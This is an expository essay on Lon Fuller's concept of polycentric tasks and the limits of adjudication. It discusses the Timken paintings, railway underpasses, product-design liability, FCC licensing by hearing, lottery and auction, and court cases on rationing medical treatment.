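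But he thought that a decider could largely overcome this kind of difficulty by learning more. A labour arbitrator who doesn't understand an industrial process can interrupt the witnesses and ask both sides to explain it. The arbitrator may learn in half an hour what would take days if the parties had to qualify experts and cross-examine them. Once he understands the process, he can decide whether the company broke the contract.

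Even if a judge had come to know the Timken paintings as well as their curators do, the museums would still have had no definite issue to argue. Choosing a football line-up is also unsuited to a hearing, although it takes no scientific knowledge.

People can give reasons for their decisions in polycentric tasks. For example, engineers can justify the angle of any girder in a bridge once they have designed the rest of it.

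### Two meanings of "polycentric"

In Fuller's web, "each crossing of strands is a distinct center for distributing tensions". His centres are points where effects meet and spread. They need not be people or offices, or decide anything. The Renoir is a centre because moving it changes where the other paintings should go.

The centres in the Ostroms' "polycentric governance", by contrast, are bodies with power to decide. Aligica and Tarko describe how the Ostroms compared small police departments near Indianapolis with the large city department serving similar neighbourhoods next door, and later extended the work to Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. Elinor Ostrom concluded that areas with departments of several sizes generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones.

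A task can be polycentric in Fuller's sense even when one person is in charge, as when a coach picks a team. A city with many independent police departments is polycentric in the Ostroms' sense, even if each department's patrols hardly affect the others and the task is therefore close to separable. Polanyi's work encourages people to confuse the two senses, because he thought that many-centred tasks are best left to many independent actors. That is a claim about how to solve such tasks, and a task would still be many-centred if the claim were false of it.

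Theil reports Fuller as concluding that polycentric issues are best left to markets, and Aligica and Tarko report him as leaving them to markets or to politics. Both accounts omit managerial direction, which Fuller named alongside contract as one of the "only two suitable methods" he could see.

### Management and negotiation

If one trust owned both museums, its director could hang the Renoir in New York and the other two pictures in Washington, then move them again next year if somebody gave the trust another Cézanne. She could change several things at once, as an interacting task requires, without deciding who was entitled to what. To do this, she would need authority over everything that interacts and an aim to judge the result by. A coach has both, but nobody was in that position with the Metropolitan and the National Gallery, which were separate institutions building their own collections.

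Negotiation can work without a common aim. The court that decided one picture at a time left both French pictures at the Metropolitan and the Bellows at the Gallery. The Metropolitan can offer the Cézanne, which adds only 1 to what it has, in exchange for the Bellows, which is worth 2 to it. The Gallery gives up 3 and gains 5. Both are better off, the total rises from 10 to 13, and neither has had to show that it was right.

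To raise the total from 13 to 14, the Metropolitan would have to hand back the Bellows, losing 2 while the Gallery gains 3. It will want something in return, such as money or the loan of another picture. If the Gallery has nothing acceptable to offer, they will stop at 13. Negotiation can also break down, or leave a party in a weak position worse off than a judge would. Fuller claims only that negotiation is a suitable way to handle such tasks, and what the actual museums did supports him. He reports that they used a somewhat complex procedure designed to meet both museums' needs as fully as possible and to be financially fair.

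There may be more than "only two" methods. Fuller himself mentions the old rule for brothers who share an inheritance, in which the elder divides it and the younger chooses, and he puts the Metropolitan in the elder's place. With the figures in the table, the Metropolitan does best by putting one French picture on its own and the other with the Bellows. The Gallery takes the pair, and the total is 14. If the Gallery divides and the Metropolitan chooses, the total is 13. The chooser ends up with 8 in both cases, so it matters a good deal who chooses. Nobody manages the museums under this rule, and they need not bargain once they have accepted it. Calling the rule a kind of contract would stretch that category to include most procedures that let people act on their own wishes.

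Politics also fits the scheme. A majority vote on each picture in turn would repeat the court's mistake. In a footnote to the labour paper, Fuller says that majority rule cannot make economic adjustments within a union's membership unless the "deal" supplements it. Legislators who trade support on one matter for support on another are negotiating, even if they formally decide each matter by vote.

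### When a court tries anyway

In his 1978 essay, Fuller names three things that can happen, sometimes together, when someone tries to solve a polycentric task by adjudication.

The decision may fail because unforeseen repercussions make it unworkable. People may then ignore it, or the court may withdraw it or have to keep changing it. How much harm this does depends on whether anyone can repair the mistake. Fuller thought the museums could have corrected at least the worst errors in a judge's division by bargaining afterwards. He was less hopeful about a wage scale, because employers and unions are reluctant to alter an arbitrator's award even when they are free to.

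The judge may instead keep the task but drop the restraints of his office. He tries out possible solutions in private conferences after the hearing, consults people who were not represented there, and guesses at unproved facts. He may do this for good reasons rather than from laziness or bias. A judge who wants to know whether the Gallery would give up the Bellows for the Cézanne will get a franker answer in private, and one setting the price of aluminium has good reason to telephone a sawmill. Fuller calls private consultations indispensable for a mediator, though they are improper for a judge. Theil counts four consequences to Fuller's three because he lists consulting unrepresented parties and assuming facts separately, but both belong to this loss of restraint.

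The judge's remaining option is to keep his procedure and change the problem to fit it. He might read "equal shares" to mean equal sale prices, ask the museums to propose a division, and hear evidence on whether the two sets of pictures would sell for the same amount at auction. Valuers can testify about that, and lawyers can cross-examine them. The judge could defend the resulting ruling, though it might give both French pictures to the same museum.

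## How much interaction is too much

A ruling in almost any lawsuit affects people who took no part in it. If every such effect makes a task polycentric, Fuller's argument rules out most of what courts do. The argument would hardly matter to judges, though, if it ruled out only tasks like picking a football team, which nobody would ask a court to do. Fuller acknowledged that almost every problem before a court has polycentric elements, often hidden ones, and that the distinction between polycentric problems and others is frequently a matter of degree.

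### The railway underpass

Fuller illustrates a hidden polycentric element with a lawsuit by someone injured at a railway crossing, in which the court finds the railway negligent for not building an underpass there. The crossing may be no different from the others on the line, and if the railway built underpasses at all of them, blasting and similar accidents might kill more people than would die at crossings with only the familiar "Stop, Look & Listen" sign. A ruling that seems only to declare the rights of two parties would then be "an inept solution for a polycentric problem".

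The example is a less clear case of interaction than it looks. Suppose that building one underpass causes 0.03 deaths on average and prevents 0.02. Building 200 would then cause six deaths and prevent four. But even a single underpass would do more harm than good on average, and a court with good evidence about that one crossing could see this. The right decision there does not depend on the decisions elsewhere. The court went wrong because nobody told it about the blasting crews. The crossings would interact if, for example, the railway could afford only twenty underpasses, because building one here would then mean not building one somewhere else.

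Effects on outsiders are much more common than interaction. Theil, who wrote after a Dutch court had ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions, treats the two as much the same. He argues that everything in the world is causally connected, so Fuller's concern should apply to tax and private law as much as to the environment, and to legislatures and markets as much as to courts. This is true of effects on outsiders, but not of interaction. A ruling that a shop must honour its refund policy may cost every shop in the country money, yet the right answer for one customer does not change when another sues.

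Theil's best example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held that states may not segregate public schools by race. The case named a few children but changed the law for millions. Theil thinks Fuller's theory has to treat the decision as an excess of judicial authority, even though the outcome was right and legislatures in states that kept black citizens from voting had failed the plaintiffs. But whether a state may exclude a child from a school because of her race is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on which school any other child attends. Assigning all the pupils in a city to schools does involve interaction, but the Court did not have to do that to decide whether segregation was lawful. *Brown* is therefore strong evidence against a limit based on the number of people affected, but much weaker evidence against one based on interaction.

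### "Significant and predominant"

Fuller's test is whether the polycentric elements have become "so significant and predominant" that a task has reached the proper limits of adjudication. He does not say how to measure significance or predominance.

One could judge whether interaction is significant by asking whether the answer to a disputed question would change if the related questions came out differently, within a plausible range. The right place for the Renoir depended on which museum had the Cézanne, and the right raise for the welders would also change with the answers to related questions. The right place for the Bellows and the answer to the vacation claim would not.

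A judge can apply this measure only if he knows how things outside the case bear on it, and the parties may have no reason to tell him. Often one of them does, though, as the railway has good reason to present evidence about blasting accidents that would help it win. Interaction is most likely to stay hidden when revealing it would help neither side, as when a union and a company would both be content with an award that another group of workers will have to pay for.

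"Predominant" is harder to apply, because it seems to require weighing the interacting parts of a case against the separable ones. A court seldom needs to do this. The test works better on single questions than on whole cases. If a dispute contains nine separable questions and one that interacts with matters outside the case, the court can decide the nine and then consider what to do about the tenth. The test is still vague, but so is "just cause", which arbitrators manage to apply. It is precise enough for cases at the extremes, such as a week's vacation and a national price list.

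### Correcting the rule in later cases

Fuller also thought that courts can deal with hidden interaction over time if they read precedents liberally and reformulate them as unforeseen problems arise. In the next underpass case, the railway can present its evidence about blasting, and the court may say that its first ruling covered only busy crossings with a poor view of the track. A third case may involve a crossing where a signal would work as well as an underpass. After several cases the rule may suit the whole line tolerably, even though no court has considered the line as a whole. Courts that read precedents literally cannot make these adjustments, so Fuller concluded that adjudication must have stricter limits where courts read them that way.

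On this view, the limits differ between legal systems and can change over time. From 1898 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered itself bound by its own decisions, but in 1966 it announced that it would depart from them when this seemed right. If Fuller is correct, the announcement widened the range of questions that British courts could handle well, although the questions had not changed.

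Todd Zywicki (2003) offers some historical support in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*. He argues that "weak precedent" helped the common law produce efficient rules, and that the law has become less efficient as the conditions that formed it have changed. But he also credits the many centres of judicial authority and the law's reliance on contract and custom, so it is hard to tell how much weak precedent contributed.

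Like Polanyi's method of dealing with one centre at a time, case-by-case correction can get stuck on a rule that any small change would make worse. It is also slow, and a third ruling does nothing for workers who died building the first underpass. Courts can learn only from the cases people bring. A traveller hurt at a crossing knows whom to sue, but if the railway pays for underpasses by putting off signal repairs, the families of people killed in a later collision may never learn that it was connected to the underpasses.

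### Administration and tax

John Allison, a public lawyer at Cambridge, argues in *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994) that polycentric disputes are more common, at least in administration, than either Fuller or the English lawyers who followed him had recognised. This may be because administrative decisions affect one another. A planning authority that allows one supermarket changes the case for the next, and a council that gives a family a house has one fewer house for everyone else on its list.

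Allison traces the difficulty to procedure. English judges rely on two opponents to bring them the facts, and the opponents have little reason to investigate how a ruling would affect others. In a companion article, *The Procedural Reason for Judicial Restraint* (1994), he treats this as a reason for judges to hold back in such disputes. It is also a reason to consider changing the procedure, and he has compared English courts with French administrative courts, which investigate for themselves. He does not conclude that courts should stay out of administration, or that Fuller's idea is useless because it applies so widely.

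A court that investigates could have found out about the blasting crews. Investigation would prevent many mistakes that people attribute to interaction but that come from missing evidence. It would help less with the Timken paintings, where missing evidence was not the main difficulty. It also shifts work from the parties to the judge. Fuller could accept this if the judge told both sides what he had found and let them answer it, but the more the judge has to find out, the less the parties' own proofs determine the result.

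Jeff King argues in the article *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008) and in *Judging Social Rights* (2012) that courts routinely decide interacting questions and that hardly anyone objects. His leading example is tax. A ruling on what counts as taxable income affects how employers pay people and how much the government collects, and so how much it must raise from others or cut from its spending.

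In *Pepper v. Hart* (1992), for example, the House of Lords decided how to tax a benefit that Malvern College gave its schoolmasters, who could educate their sons there for a fifth of the usual fee. The masters owed tax on the "cost" of this benefit to the school. The tax authority wanted to count an average share of the cost of running the school, while the masters wanted to count only the small extra cost of one more boy in a school with places to spare. The judges agreed with the masters. Their reading also affected the taxation of other workers who receive their employer's own services cheaply, such as airline staff with free flights. But the parties could still argue from the statute about which reading was right, and the answer did not depend on the rate of fuel duty, even though both affect the same public budget.

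Tax cases like this show that far-reaching consequences don't necessarily make a hearing pointless. They are weaker evidence that courts can handle interaction in the narrower sense, because someone else has already designed the tax and the court only has to interpret it.

King also argues that interaction is a property of particular issues rather than of whole areas of law. Two private-law cases in the House of Lords support him. In *Launchbury v. Morgans* (1972), passengers injured in a car wanted its owner to pay, although her husband had borrowed the car and a friend of his was driving. The judges could have extended liability to owners of family cars, or to all owners. Each rule would have affected insurance differently, but nobody had proved how, so the judges refused to choose and left reform to Parliament. Three years later, in *Miliangos v. George Frank (Textiles)*, a Swiss seller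 of yarn wanted an English court to award him Swiss francs because the pound had fallen. The majority agreed and abandoned the old rule that judgments must be in sterling. Lord Simon, dissenting, compared a judge's attention to a searchlight that makes the surrounding ground seem darker, and thought that such a change needed advice from people outside the courts. Both cases concerned private parties and money, so a rule that guarded against interaction only in "public" or "social" cases would not have covered them.

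For King, even an issue that plainly interacts with others may be fit for a court, because several factors can weaken the objection. One is judicial mandate. If a constitution or statute assigns the question to judges, those entitled to assign it have already accepted some risk of error. Another is degree, since a few foreseeable effects matter less than many unforeseeable ones. A court can also gather information by hearing experts and admitting interveners, who are outsiders permitted to argue in someone else's case. Relative competence matters too, since an official who applied a rigid rule without considering its repercussions has no advantage over a judge who heard about some of them. Finally, the court may have a flexible remedy, such as declaring a policy unlawful and leaving the authority to write another.

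These factors are sensible, but they work in different ways. Better information and a flexible remedy reduce the harm that interaction causes, while a mandate only gives the judge a reason to act despite that harm. Degree restates Fuller's own question of how much interaction is too much. Relative competence is the factor Fuller's argument most needs, because he compares courts with an ideal manager or a willing negotiator more than with the officials and legislatures that would actually decide. Theil's complaint that these officials and legislatures make the same mistakes is a serious objection to Fuller. The factors can also point in opposite directions, and King offers no formula for combining them. He thinks courts should usually move in small steps, and he treats interaction as one of four reasons for judicial restraint, along with democratic legitimacy, expertise and the need for flexibility.

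### The design of products

Henderson (1973), in *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices*, had already applied Fuller's argument to ordinary lawsuits over defective products. If a car leaves the factory with a cracked steering bolt, a court can compare the bolt with the manufacturer's drawings. It can also deal with inadvertent errors in the drawings, such as a bolt too weak for the load the engineers meant it to carry. But if the engineers deliberately chose a lighter door that protects passengers less, the court cannot judge the door by their intentions, because the plaintiff is attacking what they intended. The choice of door depends on the car's weight, price, handling and fuel use, and these depend on other design choices. A car with only ten features and three options for each could have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, designs. Henderson concluded that courts are not suited to setting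 safety standards for choices like these.

Some of Henderson's opponents tried to find a simpler question for courts. Aaron Twerski, another scholar of product liability, and three colleagues suggested in 1980 that courts look at how a manufacturer reached its decision, and that evidence of a good process should count in its defence. Henderson welcomed the attempt but answered that judges could not tell a good process from a bad one, and that the proposal did nothing about interaction, which he considered the real source of difficulty. He also doubted that it would give manufacturers better incentives. He was probably too pessimistic about some questions of process, since a court can find out whether a company ever tested its car in a side collision. It is harder for a court to decide how much testing is enough, because the company could have spent the money on better brakes.

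Critics also asked whether a court could apply Henderson's own draft statute without facing the interactions he feared. The statute would let an injured person make out a case by showing that the manufacturer could have adopted a suggested alternative without raising the cost of producing, distributing or using the product. The question is fair, but a court can compare one alternative with the actual product far more easily than it can search 59,049 designs for the best.

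American courts kept hearing these cases and mostly made them manageable through such comparisons. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's highest court let juries weigh the danger of a design against the feasibility and cost of a safer one and its drawbacks for the product and its users. The court also allowed a separate test based on what ordinary consumers expect. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, published one drafted by Henderson and Twerski that generally requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. An alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury does not qualify if it would also have introduced equal or greater dangers. The summary shows that Henderson thought the comparison workable, but it doesn't prove that he had changed his mind, because drafters have to report what courts do as well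 as what they would like. Plaintiffs now use similar arguments in lawsuits over the design of AI models.

*Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980) shows that juries can still make conflicting demands on a design. A police car slid off a wet road in New Jersey and wrapped around a steel pole, paralysing the officer driving it. His experts testified that a continuous steel frame through the sides would have protected him. Chrysler replied that this would add more than 200 pounds and about $300 to the car, and that a body that gives way absorbs the shock and protects people better in most crashes. The jury awarded more than $2 million. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict but observed that another jury might hold a manufacturer liable for making the frame too rigid.

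Suppose that for every million cars, a flexible frame leads to 6 deaths in side collisions with poles and 20 in all other crashes, while a rigid frame leads to 2 and 30. A jury that considers only pole collisions will condemn the flexible frame, and one that considers only other crashes will condemn the rigid frame, so the manufacturer loses whichever it builds. If both juries compare total deaths, they will prefer the flexible frame, with 26 deaths rather than 32. The remedy is to compare whole cars in all their uses, and the parties can argue about that comparison. But every trial begins with one injured person and one kind of crash, so jurors have to keep in mind the people the existing design has saved.

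After the verdict, Chrysler could still decide whether to build a stiffer car. It could redesign the whole vehicle, change one part, or keep the design and pay for the injuries, and its engineers could consider all the features together before deciding. The underpass case is similar if the court awards only damages. The defendant still decides what to do, although a mistaken verdict changes the cost of each option and may lead the defendant to choose a worse one.

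Courts have had more trouble when there is no alternative design to compare with the product. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court allowed a jury to find an above-ground swimming pool defective because of its slippery vinyl lining, even if no better lining existed. The jury would have to decide whether the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness, and so, in effect, whether anyone should sell such pools. Four years later the state legislature barred most claims of this kind.

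### What is left of the limit

The design cases are evidence against reading Fuller's argument as a bar on every lawsuit that involves interacting choices. A plaintiff who identifies one feasible alternative gives the court a definite issue, and the defendant can object to that alternative's effects on the rest of the product. King's account is better for such cases. Interaction is a reason for caution, which a court should weigh along with its other limitations and the failings of whoever would decide instead.

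Yet most of King's factors concern whether a court would decide well, while Fuller was asking whether the parties' arguments could control the decision. Suppose a statute told judges to divide collections like Mrs Timken's, gave them curators as assistants, and let them revise each division every year. The judges would have a mandate, good information and a flexible remedy, and they might do better than any museum director. But the museums would still have no definite issue to argue, and the judges would be doing a director's work. The limit on adjudication is close to absolute when a court must choose among a very large number of arrangements, but it is a matter of degree when the court only has to compare two.

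## Broadcast licences and medical treatment decided claim by claim

Governments sometimes distribute a scarce good by hearing one claimant at a time. American regulators did this with broadcasting licences for about half a century, and courts in several Latin American countries now do it with medical treatment. In both fields, an award to one claimant can leave less for the others, and both provide records for checking Fuller's predictions.

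### A right to be compared

Two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Congress therefore required broadcasters to hold licences, and in 1934 it created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to grant them where doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Commission could grant an application without a hearing but had to offer the applicant a hearing before refusing.

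In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its existing station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's. The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945).

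Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, held that the FCC must hear both applicants before granting either application. He wrote that if granting one application rules out the other, a later hearing for the loser is "an empty thing". At that hearing, Ashbacker would have had to show that its station would not interfere with Fetzer's, and the FCC had already found that it would. The FCC could in theory still take the frequency back, but Douglas noted that newcomers found it hard to displace an established broadcaster.

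Justice Frankfurter dissented. He thought the applicants were unlike litigants in an ordinary lawsuit because each represented the public interest before the Commission, whose expert task was to find out what that interest required. The Commission had presumably examined both applications before choosing, and Congress had left it free to decide how.

The majority were right that the two outcomes interacted, and a joint hearing lets both sides argue about which company should get the frequency. But neither company had a claim of entitlement to 1230 kilocycles. Under the statute, a licence created no property right, and the "public interest" test gave the applicants little idea of what they had to prove. *Ashbacker* guaranteed them a hearing but did not provide a clearer standard for deciding it.

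A joint hearing also has to include everyone whose application interacts with the others, which can be a large group. Suppose three towns lie in a row. A station in the middle town would interfere with one in either of the outer towns, but the outer two are far enough apart to share a frequency. The Commission values the middle station at 5 and each outer station at 3. The middle station would win a two-applicant hearing against either outer station, although licensing both outer stations would be worth 6. If the outer stations also interfere with others farther along the line, the hearing has to include those too.

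### How the Commission chose

The FCC now had to rank applicants who were all qualified. In *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1949), an appeal from one of these contests, the D.C. Circuit expected the FCC to make findings on every substantial difference between the applicants that the evidence revealed and a party relied on, and then to judge all the differences together. Each applicant therefore had good reason to raise every difference that might help its case.

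In 1965 the Commission published a list of criteria. The Commission gave most weight to spreading media ownership widely and to the "integration" of ownership with management, meaning the owners would run the station themselves. It also considered proposed programmes, past broadcasting record, efficient use of the frequency, and character. Applicants could learn from the list what to prove, but not how much local ownership would make up for a weaker record.

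Observers had complained for years that the results were inconsistent. In 1959 the law professor Bernard Schwartz, who had been chief counsel to a congressional investigation of the agencies, compared the television decisions to the old joke that English equity varied with the length of the Chancellor's foot. The Commission might prefer an experienced applicant in one case and a local newcomer in another. In lectures at Harvard in 1962, Judge Henry Friendly blamed the failure to develop definite standards. Inconsistency is hard to prove from outcomes alone, because every pair of applicants differs in several ways at once. But without weights for the criteria, a losing applicant could not show that the Commission had departed from its own rules, and the next applicant could not predict what would count.

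The same investigation found that Commissioner Richard Mack had taken money from a man connected with an applicant for a Miami television channel, and Mack resigned in 1958. Fuller had predicted that deciders would drop judicial restraints when those restraints didn't suit the task, but this case is poor evidence for him, because a bribe can also corrupt a hearing where they do, such as one about a week's vacation.

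Integration became the most important criterion in practice. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998), the order that replaced hearings with auctions, explains that the share of their time owners would spend managing the station determined how much credit they received for other merits, such as living locally, taking part in civic life or having worked in broadcasting. An owner with excellent local connections who planned to hire a manager could get no credit for those connections.

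Susan Bechtel, who had applied for a radio licence in Delaware without promising to manage the station, challenged this policy. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit held that the policy was arbitrary and unlawful. The Commission had applied it for 28 years without gathering evidence that stations run by their owners served listeners better. The FCC then froze its comparative cases, because removing integration changed the weight of almost every other criterion. Applicants had designed their ownership to suit the old criteria, and nobody could say how they would have fared under new ones.

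Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that the allocation of economic resources doesn't fit adjudicative forms, and that forcing it into them leads to inefficiency and hypocrisy. The FCC was one of his examples. A manager must look for the relevant facts himself, while a judge acts on facts that declared principles make relevant. A judge also declares rights, which must withstand some change in circumstances to mean anything. The history of licence renewals supports this point about rights. Licences originally lasted three years and gave no property right, but broadcasters who had served their audiences came to expect renewal. When the FCC kept hearings for the few renewal contests still pending in 1998, it said that this expectation would remain the most important factor.

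In *Comparative Broadcast Licensing Procedures and the Rule of Law*, Botein (1972) objected, fairly at the time, that Fuller had never tested his criticism against how the Commission actually operated, and asked whether any available alternative would do better.

Fuller's explanation also needs correcting. American regulators assign frequencies in up to three steps, deciding which band to use for television, then which channels to use in which cities, and finally who gets each licence. Most of the interaction between stations arises in the first two steps, which the FCC settled for television from 1952 through a national table of channels. A contest over Channel 9 in one city was therefore more like the single painting left "to one of the two museums". The main defect was that the Commission lacked a standard for choosing between applicants. Licensing decisions did affect one another, because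 giving one channel to a newspaper owner weakened the case for giving the next one to another newspaper owner, but this does not explain why the Commission had trouble choosing between two applicants for one licence.

### Coase's case for a price

The economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1959 that the government sell the right to use frequencies. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes him asking why anyone should rely on the FCC, "rather than the ordinary pricing mechanism", to choose between the police, a taxi service, an oil company and a broadcaster. Coase thought prices would be especially useful where there were so many uses to compare, while defenders of regulation thought this variety made expert planning necessary.

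Interference troubled Coase less than it troubled the regulators. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, summarise his reply that the government limits conflicts between users by restricting what they may do, and that property owners can limit those conflicts through prices. Suppose a taxi firm may transmit on a frequency that is worth $60,000 a year to it and $100,000 to an oil company. The oil company can buy the right for $80,000 a year, and both gain. If their signals only overlap at the edges, one company can pay the other to use less power. Neither company has to prove that its business serves the public interest.

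Coase's proposal relies on negotiation, which Fuller also recommended for polycentric tasks, though for a different reason. Coase compared the costs of each arrangement and the value it produced, so he could in principle have accepted a regulator that was cheap and accurate enough.

Prices depend on what people can pay. A police force may bid too little for a frequency because its budget doesn't reflect the value of public safety, and a private buyer has no reason to pay for benefits that go to strangers. Under Coase's proposal, someone would therefore have to set aside frequencies for such uses first, or give public bodies enough money to bid.

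Communications experts mocked the proposal and the industry opposed it. When Coase testified before the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke. The United States did not auction radio licences until July 1994.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

The government licensed mobile telephone service by all three methods within about a dozen years, which provided the comparison that Botein had wanted. *Cellular licenses*, a trade-press history from RCR Wireless, describes how FCC staff tried in 1981 to design a narrower hearing, with no oral testimony and only a few points to compare, the most important being coverage. They received nearly 200 applications. According to RCR Wireless, one company won the Los Angeles licence because it had proposed 24 cells, the areas that each transmitter serves, instead of 23. This account comes from an opinion piece critical of the process.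 If it is accurate, the Commission had found a question that an applicant could argue and win, but the answer did little to show who would run the better telephone service. Fuller had expected deciders to change problems in this way to fit their procedure.

Congress authorised lotteries in 1982, and the FCC soon used them for the remaining cellular licences. It received nearly 400,000 applications, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. Winners could sell their licences immediately, sometimes for a profit of tens of millions of dollars, so people with no intention of running a telephone company also applied. A lottery is impartial and needs no standard of merit, but this one left the winners and the real telephone companies to settle the allocation afterwards.

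Congress allowed auctions in 1993. The FCC (1999) gave Congress the average times in the table below, and RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* gives the same figures from the Commission's 1997 report. The application counts come from RCR Wireless and from Bazelon and colleagues.

| Method | Average time to award a licence | Examples of demand |
|---|---|---|
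| Comparative hearing | 720 days | Nearly 200 applications in the first cellular round |
| Lottery | 412 days | More than 5,000 applications for 30 cellular licences |
| Auction | 233 days | 30 applicants for 99 mobile telephone licences |

The Commission was defending its auctions to the legislators who had authorised them, and its averages are not a controlled comparison because it used the three methods for different licences in different years. The numbers of applicants also exaggerate the contrast, because an auction bidder could seek many licences with one application. Bazelon and colleagues note that the 30 bidders declared an interest in particular licences almost 1,800 times, or about 18 times for each licence. The lottery had some 170 applications for each licence, so the difference is still large.

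Costs are harder to compare. The FCC spent $49 million on auctions between 1994 and 1996, perhaps half of it on design and equipment that it could use again. Bazelon and colleagues found no reliable estimate of what it had spent on assigning licences before then. In 1985, FCC economists estimated that an auction in a hypothetical cellular market would cost about a sixth as much as a hearing or a lottery, counting firms' expenses and the delay to consumers as well as the government's costs. That estimate depends on their assumptions about the market.

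In *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, Kwerel and Strack (2001) expect auctions to save money that applicants would otherwise spend on lawyers and engineers to improve their chances at a hearing. That spending is mostly wasted from society's point of view, whereas bids go to the Treasury, which can spend the money or cut taxes. Kwerel and Strack were FCC staff defending the agency's policy, but this part of their argument does not depend on their figures. They also answer the objection that people could trade licences after a hearing or lottery. A company that needs many licences to build a network may have to buy from many owners, and any of them can hold out for an excessive price.

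Selling the licences one after another would have repeated the court's mistake with the paintings. A licence for Chicago may be worth more to a company that also has Detroit, but the company would have to bid on the first without knowing whether it would win the second. The FCC instead kept every licence in a sale open until nobody wanted to raise any bid, so companies could change their plans as prices moved. In the first large sale of mobile telephone licences, a group led by Sprint assembled 29 licences covering about 145 million people. The method was not perfect, however, and in a later sale one San Francisco licence went for 30 per cent more than a nearly identical one.

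Auctioning licences did not ensure a fair distribution either. Congress wanted small businesses to win licences, so the FCC reserved some for them and let them pay over ten years at low interest. NextWave, the largest winner in that auction, had foreign and domestic corporations behind it and bid far more than it could pay. It went bankrupt in 1998, and its licences went unused for years. In 2003 the Supreme Court decided that bankruptcy law prevented the FCC from cancelling them for non-payment. This auction ended in court too, but lawyers could argue the dispute because it was about the effect of a missed payment under a statute.

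Bechtel's case had left the FCC with about 150 unresolved contests involving more than 600 applications. The FCC said a routine contest could take three to five years after it ordered a hearing. Some broadcasters wanted to keep hearings because they feared that auction winners would neglect small towns. The commissioners doubted that winning a hearing made an owner any more attentive, though they had no study that settled the question. They sent the cases to auction but allowed only the existing applicants to bid.

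### Packing television stations by computer

By the 2010s the government wanted to move frequencies from television to mobile internet. Some television stations would have to stop broadcasting and many others would have to change channel. This brought back the interaction between stations' channel assignments that the table of channels had settled in 1952. In its "incentive auction" of 2016–17, the FCC bought licences from stations willing to give them up, fitted the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sold the vacant band to telephone companies.

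The value of buying out a station depends on which other stations stay. Suppose there are two channels and four stations. P and R can share a channel, but Q is too close to both to share with either, and S is too close to all three, so the four stations will not fit. Buying out Q or S solves the problem. Buying out P or R does not, because the remaining three stations would each need their own channel.

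The real problem had nearly 3,000 stations in the United States and Canada, and computer scientists at the University of British Columbia wrote software to solve it. Prices started high and fell each round. A station could accept the lower price or drop out of the bidding and stay on the air. Before lowering a station's offer, the software checked whether that station could still fit in the smaller band alongside the stations that had already chosen to stay. If it could not fit, or if the software found no arrangement in time, its price stopped falling. The FCC would then buy the station out at that price if the auction closed at that stage. In the example, once P and Q have decided to stay, they occupy both channels and the offer to S stops falling.

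The Commission first tried to clear 126 megahertz. The stations' prices came to about $86 billion, and the telephone companies bid about $23 billion. The Commission reduced the target three times and settled on 84 megahertz. Buyers paid $19.8 billion, of which about $10 billion went to 175 stations. Nearly a thousand stations changed channel.

Each owner bid the amount of money it wanted for leaving, and software dealt with interference, so no station had to prove that it deserved Channel 20 more than its neighbour did. Broadcasters did go to court beforehand over how the FCC calculated the area each station served. The D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge in 2015 without having to assign anyone a channel.

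### Two patients who lost

An auction would give scarce medical treatment to whoever could pay most, which public health services exist to prevent. So someone has to set priorities another way, and patients who lose out may ask a judge to intervene.

In early 1995 doctors gave a ten-year-old English girl with leukaemia six to eight weeks to live. Her father found a specialist willing to try more chemotherapy and, if that worked, a second bone marrow transplant. The treatment would cost £75,000, and each stage had perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. Cambridge Health Authority refused to pay because it thought the treatment was not in her interests and the money could do more good elsewhere.

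The trial judge told the authority to reconsider. He thought that where a child's life was at stake, the authority had to do more than point to tight resources and had to explain its priorities. The Court of Appeal reversed him the same day, in *R v Cambridge Health Authority, ex parte B*. Sir Thomas Bingham said that authorities have to make agonising judgments about how to spend a limited budget to the greatest advantage of the greatest number of patients, and that a court cannot make them. An anonymous donor paid for further treatment, and the girl lived until May 1996.

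To decide whether she should have the £75,000, the court would have needed to know what else the money would buy. The patients who might lose their treatment were not in court, and nobody yet knew who they were. But the trial judge had asked for better reasons and had not proposed to allocate the budget himself. The Court of Appeal's point about limited budgets is a weaker answer to that request than it would have been to an order to pay.

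South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to health care, within the state's available resources, and says that nobody may be refused emergency treatment. Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41 with chronic kidney failure, relied on these provisions when a Durban hospital refused him regular dialysis. The hospital could treat only about 30 per cent of such patients. It gave priority to those whose kidneys might recover and to those eligible for a transplant, for whom dialysis was temporary. Soobramoney's heart disease made him ineligible for a transplant.

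In *Soobramoney v Minister of Health, KwaZulu-Natal* (1997), the Constitutional Court held that dialysis two or three times a week for an incurable illness was not emergency treatment. It found the hospital's guidelines reasonable and saw no sign that the hospital had applied them unfairly to Soobramoney, who died soon after the ruling. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, wrote that judges would be slow to interfere with rational decisions made in good faith by the political and medical authorities responsible.

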